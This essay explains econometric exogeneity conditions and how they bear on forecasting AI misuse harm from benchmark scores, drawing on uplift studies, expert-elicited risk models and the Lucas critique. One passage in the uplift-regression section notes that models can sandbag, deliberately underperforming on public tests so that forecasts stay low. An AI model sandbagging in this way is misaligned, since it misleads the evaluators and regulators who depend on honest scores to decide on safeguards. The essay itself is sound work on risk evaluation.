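# Weak exogeneity and forecasting harm from AI benchmark scores when developers train for the benchmarks

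## How are benchmark scores used to forecast harm?

Weak exogeneity is a condition from econometrics, the branch of statistics that deals with economic data. Roughly, when it holds, an analyst can learn how one quantity depends on another without modeling what determines the second. The condition is relevant to researchers' newer efforts to use a new AI model's scores on standard tests to forecast the harm it will do.

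A benchmark is a fixed, published set of tasks that anyone can run on many AI models and mark in the same way. Cybench, for instance, consists of 40 hacking puzzles from security competitions, and a model's benchmark score (S) is the share of them that it solves. Running the puzzles is faster and cheaper than finding out what people do with a model once they have it. Harm (H) can mean the damage that follows when a model is in use, or the added ability to do damage. Researchers mostly study the second, because they cannot ask volunteers to cause real damage. They give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then ask everyone to attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task. The model's uplift is how much better people do with it than without it.

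Forecasters can fit a regression to such pairs and use it to predict a new model's uplift from its score. They plot each older model's uplift against its score and fit the line that passes closest to the points. In an invented example, the line puts uplift (performance with AI divided by performance without it) at 1 plus 0.02 for every point of score, so a score of 50 corresponds to an uplift of 2.0. A new model that scores 70, and that nobody has yet tested with human subjects, gets a forecast of 2.4.

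Statisticians describe the same data with a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of score and harm. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$f(S, H) = f(H \mid S)\, f(S)$$

The first factor is the conditional model, a statistical model of how harm is distributed at a given score. The second is the marginal model, a statistical model of how the scores come about, which for AI includes whatever developers do in training. The forecaster in the example used only the conditional model and never asked why the new AI model scored 70. The split always holds because it is an identity of probability. Exogeneity conditions concern whether the conditional model can be estimated on its own, and whether it will still hold once scores arise in a different way.

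### A regression from scores to uplift

The procedure in the invented example is close to a real proposal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should routinely measure uplift in experiments that compare people working alone, the AI model working alone, and the two together. It expresses uplift as the ratio used above, so that 1 means no gain and 5 means a fivefold gain. If people could do nothing without the AI model, the ratio is infinite, and the paper proposes treating that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible.

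The difficulty is time. A large study with human subjects can take months, while developers put out new models far more often. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest reusing the experiments on older models through a regression:

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Here $U$ is the uplift for one danger, each $BM$ is a score on a public benchmark, and each $\beta$ is the weight on that benchmark. Once analysts have estimated the weights from past data, a developer could forecast the uplift of a new minor model version from its scores alone. The developer would still run human trials as spot checks and when the forecast passes a threshold fixed in advance. The benchmarks would depend on the danger. For biological weapons they might be a biology exam and a test of instruction-following, and for cyberattacks they might be tests of coding and exploit-writing.

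Nobody has fitted this regression yet, and there is little data for it. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI models on harmful tasks. Five of them report a total of nine uplift ratios across four tasks. A regression on more than a few benchmarks would soon have as many weights as observations.

The proposal assumes that the weights carry over to a new model, meaning that a point on a given benchmark corresponds to as much uplift in the new model as it did in the old ones. The restriction to minor versions makes this easier to believe, since a minor version presumably shares most of its training with its predecessor. The rule for human trials also gives some protection, but mainly against scores that overstate what a model can do, since these may push the forecast over the threshold and trigger a trial that corrects it. If scores understate what the model can do, the forecast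 stays low, no trial follows, and only a lucky spot check would reveal the error. Scores could be too low because, as the same paper warns, models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on public tests.

### Risk models that experts fill in

When there are too few data for a regression, experts can supply the conditional model from judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of this approach for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In the study's scenario, a criminal gang uses deceptive emails to get into a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The pilot covered only the creation and deployment of the malware.

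The researchers picked five Cybench tasks and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the probability that a gang with access to that model would succeed. They started from a 25% probability of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The estimate rose to 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025 and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

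Those ranges come from very few experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread what was asked. The experts worked in two groups, which saw the same scores but disagreed about the conditional model. One group held that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other held that competition puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware development is messy, so solving puzzles proves little. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement.

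SaferAI then built a full method on the pilot. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to be able to state, for example, that a score above some level implies with 90% confidence an expected annual damage of more than $1 billion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculate expected damage per year as a product:

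$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The probability of success is itself a product, with one term for each step of the attack. Each term, $P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$, is the probability that step $i$ succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and the AI model's benchmark result is $B$. The other three factors also depend on $B$. Together they form a model of harm conditional on the benchmark score, based on expert judgement instead of the data a regression would use.

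Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI models of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. The size of the increase is uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the human experts expected a far larger increase than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and ask readers not to take them as a forecast.

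Murray and colleagues also explain that they rely on judgement because no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to uplift in any of the factors. Direct uplift studies would be better evidence, but they cover only AI models that already exist, whereas a mapping from scores can extend to models that nobody has built. Extending it this way requires the mapping to stay the same. Murray and colleagues describe their risk models as "static, forward-looking mappings" from capabilities to risks, but they acknowledge that criminals change their methods from year to year and that the models leave out any improvement in defences.

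When experts assess a puzzle, Murray and colleagues encourage them to infer what broader abilities an AI model would have if it could solve every task up to that level, and not to ask only whether the puzzle resembles a step in an attack. The experts then forecast harm from those abilities. Inferring ability from a score is sound only if models achieve their scores in the way the experts imagine. Murray and colleagues note that near-perfect scores can result from training on the benchmark's own data, so they choose benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. These benchmarks remain useful for distinguishing between models, but the problem persists because such training can raise a score long before it reaches the maximum.

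In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was given, on all ten attempts at each. The pilot's experts had treated this case as hypothetical about a year earlier. Because scores cannot rise any further, the mapping gives the same 40–65% for every stronger model. Anthropic judged that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models and shifted its focus to real software.

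### Forecasts conditional on a named score

A simpler kind of forecast, used for biological risk, estimates the probability of disaster directly from a test result, without modeling the steps of an attack. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked how likely people are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under thirteen assumptions about the results AI models had reached by early 2026. One assumption was that an AI model would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments.

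The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% unconditionally and at 1.5% if an AI model matched the top team. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, had the test carried out with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied that their estimate should increase fivefold.

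It is less clear whether these figures should be taken at face value. Someone who expects a result only after 2030, and is asked to suppose it happens by early 2026, may well picture a world in which AI has advanced unusually fast across the board. The 1.5% would then be an estimate of the risk in that world, and the estimate should be lower for a model that reached the score without the other advances. The survey also shows how much the conditional model depends on things other than AI. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

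Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses capability tests to estimate annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Eleven outside reviewers also gave their own estimates. A later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, replaced the benchmark with a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory. The forecasters recorded in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Inferring risk from a trial takes fewer steps than inferring it from a benchmark, but requires running one.

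### Developers see the same benchmarks

All of these forecasts predict harm from a benchmark score, and the companies whose models are scored can see the benchmarks too. A benchmark is meant to measure capability (C), an underlying ability that nobody can observe directly. Part of a score may instead reflect benchmark-specific gain (G), which comes from training or tuning for the benchmark and adds nothing to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a common concern that developers optimise heavily for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering scores. In the invented example, if the older models' scores reflected capability alone but 20 of the new model's 70 points came from training for the test, the new model is only as capable as an older model that scored 50. Its uplift is then 2.0, and the forecast of 2.4 is too high. If the older models had all gained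 the same 20 points, the fitted line would already account for them and the forecast would be right. The error comes from a change in how scores are produced. On tests of dangerous abilities, developers may have a reason to prefer a low score, because a high one can oblige them to add safeguards before release. If they lower their scores for this reason, G is negative and the forecast is too low.

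No published work appears to have applied the econometric conditions for exogeneity to forecasting harm from benchmark scores. The nearest is *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an economic model in which a score equals an AI model's true quality plus a systematic bias and random noise. The bias covers leaked test questions and strategic optimisation for the benchmark, and the noise grows as a fixed benchmark loses its validity. This describes how well a score indicates quality, while exogeneity concerns the relation between scores and harm, including whether a relation estimated on past AI models still holds after developers change how they train. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks degrade under optimisation pressure and recommend bringing econometricians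 into AI forecasting. For now, the implications of weak exogeneity for benchmark scores have to be worked out from its definition.

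## What do weak exogeneity and variation-free parameters mean?

Economists long used "exogenous" without an unambiguous definition. Loosely, a variable was exogenous to an equation if it arose outside it, as rainfall does in an equation for the price of wheat. Economists usually treated an explanatory variable as exogenous if it was uncorrelated with the disturbance, the part of the outcome that the variable leaves unexplained. The econometricians Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979) pointed out in *Exogeneity* that this lack of correlation may hold by construction. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the explanatory variable whatever the data look like.

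They proposed a definition based on the joint distribution of the observed variables and on what the analyst wants to know. A variable is exogenous for a given purpose if the analyst can take its values as given without losing relevant information. In their 1983 *Econometrica* article, they call the basic version of this condition weak exogeneity. Strong and super exogeneity add further conditions.

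### The definition

A parameter is a fixed number that helps determine the shape of a distribution, such as a mean or a slope. The definition starts from the split of the joint distribution into a conditional and a marginal model, now with the parameters written in:

$$f(S, H; \theta) = f(H \mid S; \varphi_1)\, f(S; \varphi_2)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the joint distribution, $\varphi_1$ for those of the conditional model and $\varphi_2$ for those of the marginal model. The parameter of interest, $\psi$, is whatever the forecaster wants to know. The score $S$ is weakly exogenous for $\psi$ if two requirements hold:

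1. $\psi$ is a function of $\varphi_1$ alone.
2. $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are variation free. If $\Phi_1$ is the set of admissible values of $\varphi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ the set of admissible values of $\varphi_2$, then the admissible pairs make up the whole product $\Phi_1 \times \Phi_2$.

Nymoen (2014) explains in *Exogeneity*, a lecture for economics students in Oslo, that the first requirement keeps $\psi$ from depending directly on the marginal parameters and the second keeps it from depending on them indirectly.

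The bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, is the simplest case in which both hold. Five numbers describe it: the mean and variance of each variable, and their correlation. Lecture notes by the econometrician Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, show how to exchange them for five others. Applied to scores and harm, the conditional model is the line

$$H = \alpha + \beta S + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

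with $\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(S, H)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$ and $\alpha = \mu_H - \beta\mu_S$. So $\varphi_1$ consists of the intercept $\alpha$, the slope $\beta$ and the error variance $\sigma^2$, while $\varphi_2$ consists of the mean and variance of the scores. If the forecaster wants $\beta$, the first requirement holds because $\beta$ is part of $\varphi_1$. The second holds as long as nothing further restricts the numbers, since any slope can then occur with any average score.

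### When the conditional model does not contain the answer

A forecaster may know the conditional model perfectly and still be unable to work out the quantity of interest. In the invented example from earlier, the first requirement holds for the slope of 0.02, which belongs to the conditional model, but not for the average uplift of all the AI models that developers will release next year. That average is 2.0 if their mean score is 50 and 2.4 if it is 70, and the forecaster needs the marginal model to work out the mean score.

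*Exogeneity Revisited*, a draft by the causal inference researcher Judea Pearl (2010), illustrates the difference with two yes-or-no variables. Suppose, with invented percentages, that 40% of the AI models that pass a test do harm, as do 10% of those that fail. The odds of harm are then 2 to 3 for models that pass and 1 to 9 for the rest, so passing multiplies the odds by six. Pearl shows that this odds ratio depends only on the conditional distribution, so it stays at six however many models pass. Other quantities do depend on how many pass. For example, 25% of all models do harm if half of them pass, and 34% do if four in five pass.

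Pearl turns this into a check that does not depend on the parameterization. If two joint distributions can have the same conditional model but different values of the quantity of interest, the conditional model does not determine that quantity.

The failure of the first requirement that matters most for forecasting harm is harder to notice. The forecaster usually wants to know how much harm rises with capability, but the regression estimates how much it rises with the score. If benchmark-specific gain varies between AI models, these two slopes generally differ, by an amount that depends on how the scores came about. More data would not help a forecaster who mistakes one slope for the other, because it would only bring the estimate closer to the slope for scores.

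### Parameters that can vary freely

The second requirement is that the parameters be variation-free. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Based on Exogeneity* (Zhang, Zhang and Schölkopf, 2015) describes this as meaning that the values one set of parameters can take do not depend on the values of the other. Econometricians also call this the absence of cross-restrictions. Suppose an analyst plots slopes on one axis and average scores on the other. If the parameters are variation-free, the possible pairs fill a whole rectangle. If some slopes can occur only with low average scores, part of the rectangle is missing.

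The shape matters because of the way statisticians estimate parameters. Maximum likelihood, the most common method, selects the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. For independent observations on AI models $i = 1, \dots, n$, the logarithm of that probability is a sum of two parts:

$$\log L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(H_i \mid S_i; \varphi_1) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(S_i; \varphi_2)$$

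Only the first part contains $\varphi_1$. If every pair $(\varphi_1, \varphi_2)$ is admissible, the analyst can choose the $\varphi_1$ that maximizes the first part and ignore the second. With a missing corner, the best $\varphi_1$ and the best $\varphi_2$ may form an inadmissible pair. The analyst then has to choose them together, so the data on scores affect the estimate of the slope.

A Bayesian analyst, who describes uncertainty about parameters with probabilities, reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Suppose the analyst's initial beliefs about $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are independent. Zhang and colleagues explain that these beliefs remain independent after the analyst sees the data, provided that each set of parameters is sufficient to describe its own part of the distribution. Learning what typical scores are would then not change the analyst's beliefs about harm at a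 given score, although it should when the parameters are not variation free.

Pearl objects that a literal reading of the condition makes exogeneity depend on notation, which he finds inconceivable for a useful concept. The joint distribution of pass or fail and harm or no harm can be written with four probabilities, one for each combination. All four then appear in both the marginal and the conditional model, so it seems that no variable could ever be exogenous. The same distribution can also be written with the probability of passing, the probability of harm after a pass and the probability of harm after a fail. The two models then share no parameter, so every variable seems to be exogenous.

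This is a fair criticism of some textbook versions, which only compare the symbols in the two formulas. The version that Zhang and colleagues use avoids it by requiring only that a suitable way of writing the parameters exists. But that makes the second requirement easy to meet. If the joint distribution of the two yes-or-no variables is unrestricted, the second way of writing it always works. The requirement matters only when we have a reason to exclude certain combinations, and that reason has to come from knowledge of how the variables arise.

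### A market that must be stable

Pollock gives an example of such knowledge, the cobweb model of an agricultural market. Farmers decide how much to grow on the basis of last season's price. Once they have harvested the crop, the amount they bring to market determines the new price:

$$p_t = \beta q_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$$q_t = \pi p_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

$p_t$ and $q_t$ are the logarithms of price and quantity in season $t$, measured from their averages, so small values are roughly percentage deviations from normal. The disturbances $\varepsilon_t$ and $\nu_t$ are unrelated to each other, because events on the farm have little to do with events at the market. The first equation is the conditional model, with $\beta$ as the parameter of interest, and the second is the marginal model. Past prices are already known in each season, so both models can take them as given.

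Suppose that $\beta$ is −1.5 and $\pi$ is 0.5. If the price is 10% above normal, farmers grow 5% more for the next season, and the price falls to 7.5% below normal. They then grow 3.75% less, and the price rises to about 5.6% above normal. Every season the deviation changes sign and shrinks to three quarters of its previous size. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the general rule:

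$$p_t = \beta\pi p_{t-1} + (\varepsilon_t + \beta\nu_t)$$

The swings die out only if $|\beta\pi| < 1$. With $\beta$ at −2.5 and $\pi$ still at 0.5, the product is −1.25, so a 10% deviation grows to 12.5% and then 15.6%.

If any $\beta$ can occur with any $\pi$, then $q_t$ is weakly exogenous for $\beta$. But an economist may have good reason to think that real markets do not swing ever more wildly, and may therefore allow only stable combinations of $\beta$ and $\pi$. Then $|\beta|$ must be below 2 when $\pi = 0.5$, and below 1.25 when $\pi = 0.8$. The parameters are no longer variation free, and Pollock concludes that $q_t$ is no longer weakly exogenous for $\beta$. An economist who studied only the relation between quantity and price would miss the information about $\beta$ in the farmers' behavior.

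The older definitions of exogeneity classify quantity in this market differently. Econometricians call a variable predetermined if it is uncorrelated with present and future disturbances, and strictly exogenous if it is uncorrelated with past ones as well. Quantity is predetermined in the price equation, with or without the stability condition, because farmers cannot react to a disturbance that has not happened yet. It is not strictly exogenous, because they do react to last season's price. The stability condition prevents weak exogeneity, which the farmers' reaction would not do by itself. The older definitions ignore such restrictions.

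The market also shows that weak exogeneity depends on the parameter of interest. Without the stability condition, quantity is weakly exogenous for $\beta$. But an economist who wants to know how quickly swings die out needs $\beta\pi$, which includes a parameter of the farmers' equation, so the first requirement fails. Nymoen makes the same point about a more general system in which two variables depend on each other's past values. One variable is weakly exogenous for its immediate effect on the other, but not for the parameters that determine whether the system is stable.

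### A safeguard rule that ties scores to harm

Something similar could happen with benchmarks. No such rule exists, but imagine that the average harm at score $S$ is $\beta S$, in arbitrary units, and that a regulator requires costly safeguards for any AI model whose predicted harm exceeds 3. Developers want to avoid the cost, so they keep their average score, $\mu_S$, low enough that

$$\beta\mu_S \le 3$$

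If $\beta$ is 2, the average score can be at most 1.5. If $\beta$ is 3, it can be at most 1. A slope of 3 and an average score of 1.5 are each possible, but they cannot occur together. The slope belongs to the conditional model and the average score to the marginal model, so the parameters are not variation free. Scores are therefore not weakly exogenous for $\beta$, even though $\beta$ meets the first requirement by being a parameter of the conditional model.

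A forecaster who looks only at the conditional model wastes information about $\beta$. Suppose the forecaster has data on a few AI models, and the regression estimates $\beta$ at 2.3, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 3.1. Suppose also that developers' average score is known to be 1.4. The rule then implies that $\beta$ is at most 3/1.4, or about 2.1, because with a steeper slope developers would have kept their scores lower. The average score alone therefore excludes about 60% of the interval, including the regression's estimate of 2.3.

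The closer developers come to the limit, the more their scores reveal about $\beta$. If their average score were 0.5, the rule would imply only that $\beta$ is at most 6, which was already very likely from the regression. If they always aimed exactly at the limit, an average score of 1.5 would reveal that $\beta$ is 2 without any data on harm. When the true slope is well inside the bound, the advantage of using the rule also disappears as data accumulate, because the regression alone soon rules out the same values.

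The rule does not bias the regression. Least squares compares the harm of AI models with different scores, so why developers chose those scores does not matter as long as the average harm at each score is still $\beta S$. With $\beta = 2$, models that score 0.5, 1 and 1.5 do harm of 1, 2 and 3 on average. The line through these points has a slope of 2, and would have the same slope if developers had also released models that score 4.

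This conclusion depends on how developers keep their scores down. The example assumes that they build weaker AI models or hold back models with high scores. If they instead held back models that had turned out unusually harmful for their score in private trials, the released models would be the safer ones, and the regression would understate harm. A negative benchmark-specific gain ($G$) would be a more serious problem than wasted information, because it would change the harm at a given score.

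The loss of information is also likely to be small in practice, because the inequality contains the true slope, which no regulator knows. A real rule would have to use an estimate, $b$, and limit developers to $b\mu_S \le 3$. If the true slope is 3 but the regulator estimates it as 2, developers can let their average score rise to 1.5, which makes the pair (3, 1.5) possible after all. A good estimate would still make that pair unlikely, so the link between the true slope and the average score would weaken but not immediately disappear.

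However, once the regulator has published $b$, the forecaster can treat it as a known number. The highest average score that avoids safeguards is $3/b$, whatever the true slope is. Developers who react only to this limit reveal nothing more about $\beta$. Any information about $\beta$ in the estimate came from earlier data on scores and harm, which the forecaster can use directly if they are public. Past harm influences later scores through $b$, much as past prices influence quantities in the cobweb market. This rules out strong exogeneity, but weak exogeneity can still hold.

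The exception is a developer that knows more than the public. If a company has run its own uplift trials and found that its AI models are more dangerous per point of score than outsiders believe, it may aim for lower scores or delay a release. Its scores then contain some information about the true slope that the published data lack. It would be hard to judge how much, because companies also have commercial and technical reasons for what they release.

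### A regression with no causal meaning

Pollock notes that Engle and colleagues changed the meaning of "exogenous" so much that they find weak exogeneity in equations with no structural interpretation, meaning they do not describe any mechanism in the world. Weak exogeneity still sounds like a causal condition because "exogenous" ordinarily means "coming from outside".

Suppose harm and the score follow a bivariate normal distribution, which does not indicate which variable is the cause. An analyst can factor it into the distribution of harm given the score times the distribution of the score, or into the distribution of the score given harm times the distribution of harm. If both variables have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the slope is 0.6 in either direction. Zhang and colleagues, following the 1983 article, explain that both factorizations satisfy the definition of weak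 exogeneity. The score is weakly exogenous for the slope of harm on score, and harm is weakly exogenous for the slope of score on harm. If weak exogeneity implied causation, each variable would have to cause the other.

Weak exogeneity sometimes holds in only one direction, as another example by Zhang and colleagues shows. To adapt it to benchmarks, suppose that scores form two clusters, one for weak AI models and one for strong ones, and that harm is a linear function of the score plus normally distributed noise. The slope, intercept and noise can take any values wherever the clusters lie, so the score is weakly exogenous for the parameters of the line. If we instead predict the score from harm, the best guess depends on where the clusters lie, which also affects the distribution of harm. The parameters of score given harm and those of the distribution of harm therefore restrict each other,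 so harm is not weakly exogenous for the parameters of score given harm.

Zhang and colleagues use this asymmetry to infer which of two variables causes the other. They argue that if one variable causes another and the two have no common cause, the cause must be exogenous in this sense. Finding exogeneity in only one direction would then identify the cause. But capability is an obvious common cause of scores and harm, since a capable AI model both scores well and is useful to an attacker. A regression of harm on scores may therefore satisfy weak exogeneity even though the score has no effect on harm.

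A forecaster does not always need a causal relation. A doctor can predict illness from a thermometer reading even though the reading does not cause the illness. But according to Pollock, the parameters of a purely statistical regression reflect the joint distribution of its variables, and we can expect them to stay constant only while that distribution does. Developers change that distribution when they train for a benchmark.

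Hendry and Santos (2010) point out in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* that even when the parameters are variation-free, $\varphi_1$ can still change when $\varphi_2$ does. Suppose the slope is 2 and the average score is 1, and a change in training then moves the slope to 1 and the average score to 1.5. Both pairs may lie in the product space, and scores may have been weakly exogenous for the slope in each period. A forecaster who estimated the slope before the change would still predict twice the true harm afterwards.

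## Which condition does a forecast need once developers change how they train?

A slope that moves from 2 to 1 makes only forecasts that extend past the change less accurate, so the condition a forecaster needs depends on the task. Engle, Hendry and Richard defined one for each of three tasks. Weak exogeneity is enough to estimate the parameter of interest from past data. Strong exogeneity is for forecasting several periods ahead, when the forecaster has to project the scores first. Super exogeneity is for forecasting after something has changed the marginal model, such as a new way of training. Strong and super exogeneity both include weak exogeneity. Despite its name, super exogeneity does not include strong exogeneity, because the relation between scores and harm can stay the same after a change in training even if past harm influences scores.

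If the joint distribution of scores and harm stays fixed, a regression forecasts well even when it does not recover the parameter of interest. Suppose that training for the benchmark has always doubled scores, so that an AI model with a capability of 35 scores 70. If uplift equals 1 plus 0.04 for each point of capability, it equals 1 plus 0.02 for each point of score. A forecaster who mistakes 0.02 for the effect of capability underestimates that effect by half, but still correctly forecasts an uplift of 2.4 for the model that scores 70. If developers then stopped training for the benchmark, the same model would score 35 and the forecast would fall to 1.7, although its uplift would still be 2.4.

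### Projecting scores after an incident

Strong exogeneity adds to weak exogeneity the requirement that past harm does not help to predict scores once past scores are known:

$$f(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, S_{t-2}, \dots, H_{t-1}, H_{t-2}, \dots) = f(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, S_{t-2}, \dots)$$

Economists then say that harm does not "Granger-cause" scores, after the econometrician Clive Granger. A developer that has already run the benchmark on a new AI model does not need this condition, because the score is known. SaferAI's risk models do not need it either, because they estimate the damage at whatever score the user supplies. But forecasting the damage done in 2028 requires first forecasting the scores of the AI models in use that year. Under strong exogeneity, the forecaster can do the two steps separately, projecting the scores from past scores alone and then putting the result into the conditional model.

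An incident can throw off a forecaster's projection of benchmark scores. Suppose the leading AI model scored 50 on a test of dangerous biology last year and 60 this year. A forecaster extends the trend to 70 and expects an uplift of 2.4. Then somebody uses this year's model in an attack, and developers remove hazardous texts from the next model's training data. That model scores 55, and its uplift is 2.1, exactly what the conditional model gives for that score. The forecast was too high because the forecaster projected the wrong score. News of the attack would have helped correct the projection, but a longer record of scores would not have.

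Feedback from harm to later scores is likely, since the public and regulators expect developers to react to incidents. It can also raise scores. After a wave of cyberattacks, developers might train AI models to find and repair security flaws, which would probably improve the models' results on hacking tests too. A forecaster can allow for feedback by predicting next year's scores from this year's scores and harm, then next year's harm from those scores, and repeating both steps for each later year. This requires a model of how developers respond to harm, and an error in one year's harm forecast carries over into the next year's score forecast.

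Safeguards complicate this, because they do not always affect the score. If a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and the benchmark is run on that version, the score falls along with the harm. If the benchmark is run on a version without the safeguards, the model still scores 70 but causes less harm in use. The projected score is then correct, but the conditional model predicts too much harm from it. Strong exogeneity does not prevent this error, because it concerns only how scores respond to past harm.

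### A conditional model that stays put

Variation-free parameters can still change together, as Hendry and Santos point out. For example, the law may allow any income tax rate with any sales tax rate, but a government that cuts one may raise the other to make up the revenue.

Super exogeneity excludes this by adding an invariance condition to weak exogeneity. Hendry and Santos write it as

$$\frac{\partial \varphi_1}{\partial \varphi_2'} = 0 \quad \text{for all } \varphi_2 \in C^{\varphi_2}$$

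The symbol $\varphi_1$ lists the parameters of the conditional model and $\varphi_2$ lists those of the marginal model, so the formula covers one derivative for each pairing of a parameter in $\varphi_1$ with one in $\varphi_2$. With normally distributed scores and harm, there are six derivatives. The intercept, slope and error variance must each stay the same when either the average score or the variance of scores changes.

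$C^{\varphi_2}$ is a class of interventions that change the marginal model. Hendry and Santos restrict the condition to such a class because no process is invariant to every possible change. Hendry (2017) gives the example of a driver who brakes to stop a car, which fails if someone has cut the brake cable or the fluid is too low. The relation between pedal and speed may hold however the driver presses the pedal, but it depends on a mechanism that some interventions damage.

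A developer could train an AI model on a benchmark's answer key until it recited every answer, which would give it a perfect score and no new ability. No benchmark score can therefore be super exogenous for every conceivable change in training. A claim of super exogeneity is meaningful only if it names the changes it covers, such as "more computing power, with the same kinds of data and the same exposure to the test". A claim about a narrower class of changes is easier to believe but covers less. Forecasters cannot simply choose a convenient class, because developers decide which changes occur.

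### The Lucas critique

Economists had met this problem before the 1983 article named it. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the large statistical models of the day could not show what a new economic policy would do. People base their decisions partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so the relations estimated under the old policy would change too.

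Lucas considered consumption the easiest example to discuss with confidence. In a theory that Lucas takes from Milton Friedman, households spend according to their permanent income, roughly the steady income they can expect over the long run. Economists observe only current income, which also includes temporary gains and losses:

$$c = k\,y_p + u, \qquad y = y_p + v$$

Here $c$ is consumption, $y$ is current income, $y_p$ is permanent income and $v$ is the temporary part. The disturbance $u$ covers other influences on spending, and $u$, $v$ and $y_p$ are independent of each other. An economist who regresses consumption on current income finds the slope

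$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = k\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y_p)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_p) + \mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

Suppose households spend 90% of permanent income, average income is $30,000, and the variance of permanent income is three times that of temporary income. The line that predicts spending from current income then has a slope of 0.9 × 3/4, or 0.675, and an intercept of $6,750. It predicts spending well as long as nothing changes. Households with a current income of $40,000 spend $33,750 on average, which is less than 90% of their current income because many of them are having an unusually good year.

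Suppose the government permanently raises everyone's income by $1,000 a year, and everyone knows it. Households spend $900 more, but the economist's line predicts an increase of only $675. Suppose instead that the government pays and collects random temporary amounts that average zero and triple the variance of temporary income. Current income now predicts permanent income less well, and the slope falls to 0.9 × 3/6, or 0.45. Households with a current income of $40,000 now spend $31,500 on average, $2,250 less than the old line predicts.

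Lucas's argument is a claim that super exogeneity fails. The mean and variance of income belong to the marginal model, and the intercept and slope of the line belong to the conditional model. The permanent raise increased the mean and moved the intercept up by $225. The random payments increased the variance and changed both the slope and the intercept. If the class of interventions includes either policy, the invariance condition does not hold, even though households spent 90% of their permanent income throughout.

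Hendry and Santos list three ways super exogeneity can fail, and two of them occur in this example. Current income was never weakly exogenous for the 90% that households spend out of permanent income, because the regression estimated 0.675 instead. The random payments then changed the regression slope while the 90% stayed constant. In the third way, the policy changes the parameter of interest itself, as it would if households became nervous and began to spend only 80%.

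Scores may fail in the same ways, although this is an extrapolation from economics. If scores take the place of current income and capability takes the place of permanent income, a regression of harm on scores can miss the parameter of interest. Its slope can also change when training changes, even if a given capability remains as dangerous as before. The harm from a given capability can change too, for example if the new training includes safeguards.

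A good forecasting record does not show that a forecast will stay accurate once developers change how they train. Lucas accepted that the large economic models forecast well in the short term, and pointed out that forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating them often and adjusting the intercept after a run of errors. He thought this success was no evidence that simulations of a new policy would be accurate. Similarly, a regression that has correctly predicted the uplift of several minor versions of an AI model has been tested only on the training methods that those versions shared.

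Economists dispute how often the Lucas critique matters in practice. Using a theoretical model, Lucas calculated that economists who treated a temporary investment tax credit as permanent could understate its effect by a factor of about 4.5, or 7 in an extreme case. But Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the articles that cited Lucas and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also used tests of super exogeneity to reject it for UK money demand. According to the economist Francesco Sergi, Keynesian economists replied to Lucas that their models' parameters had remained stable through the 1970s.

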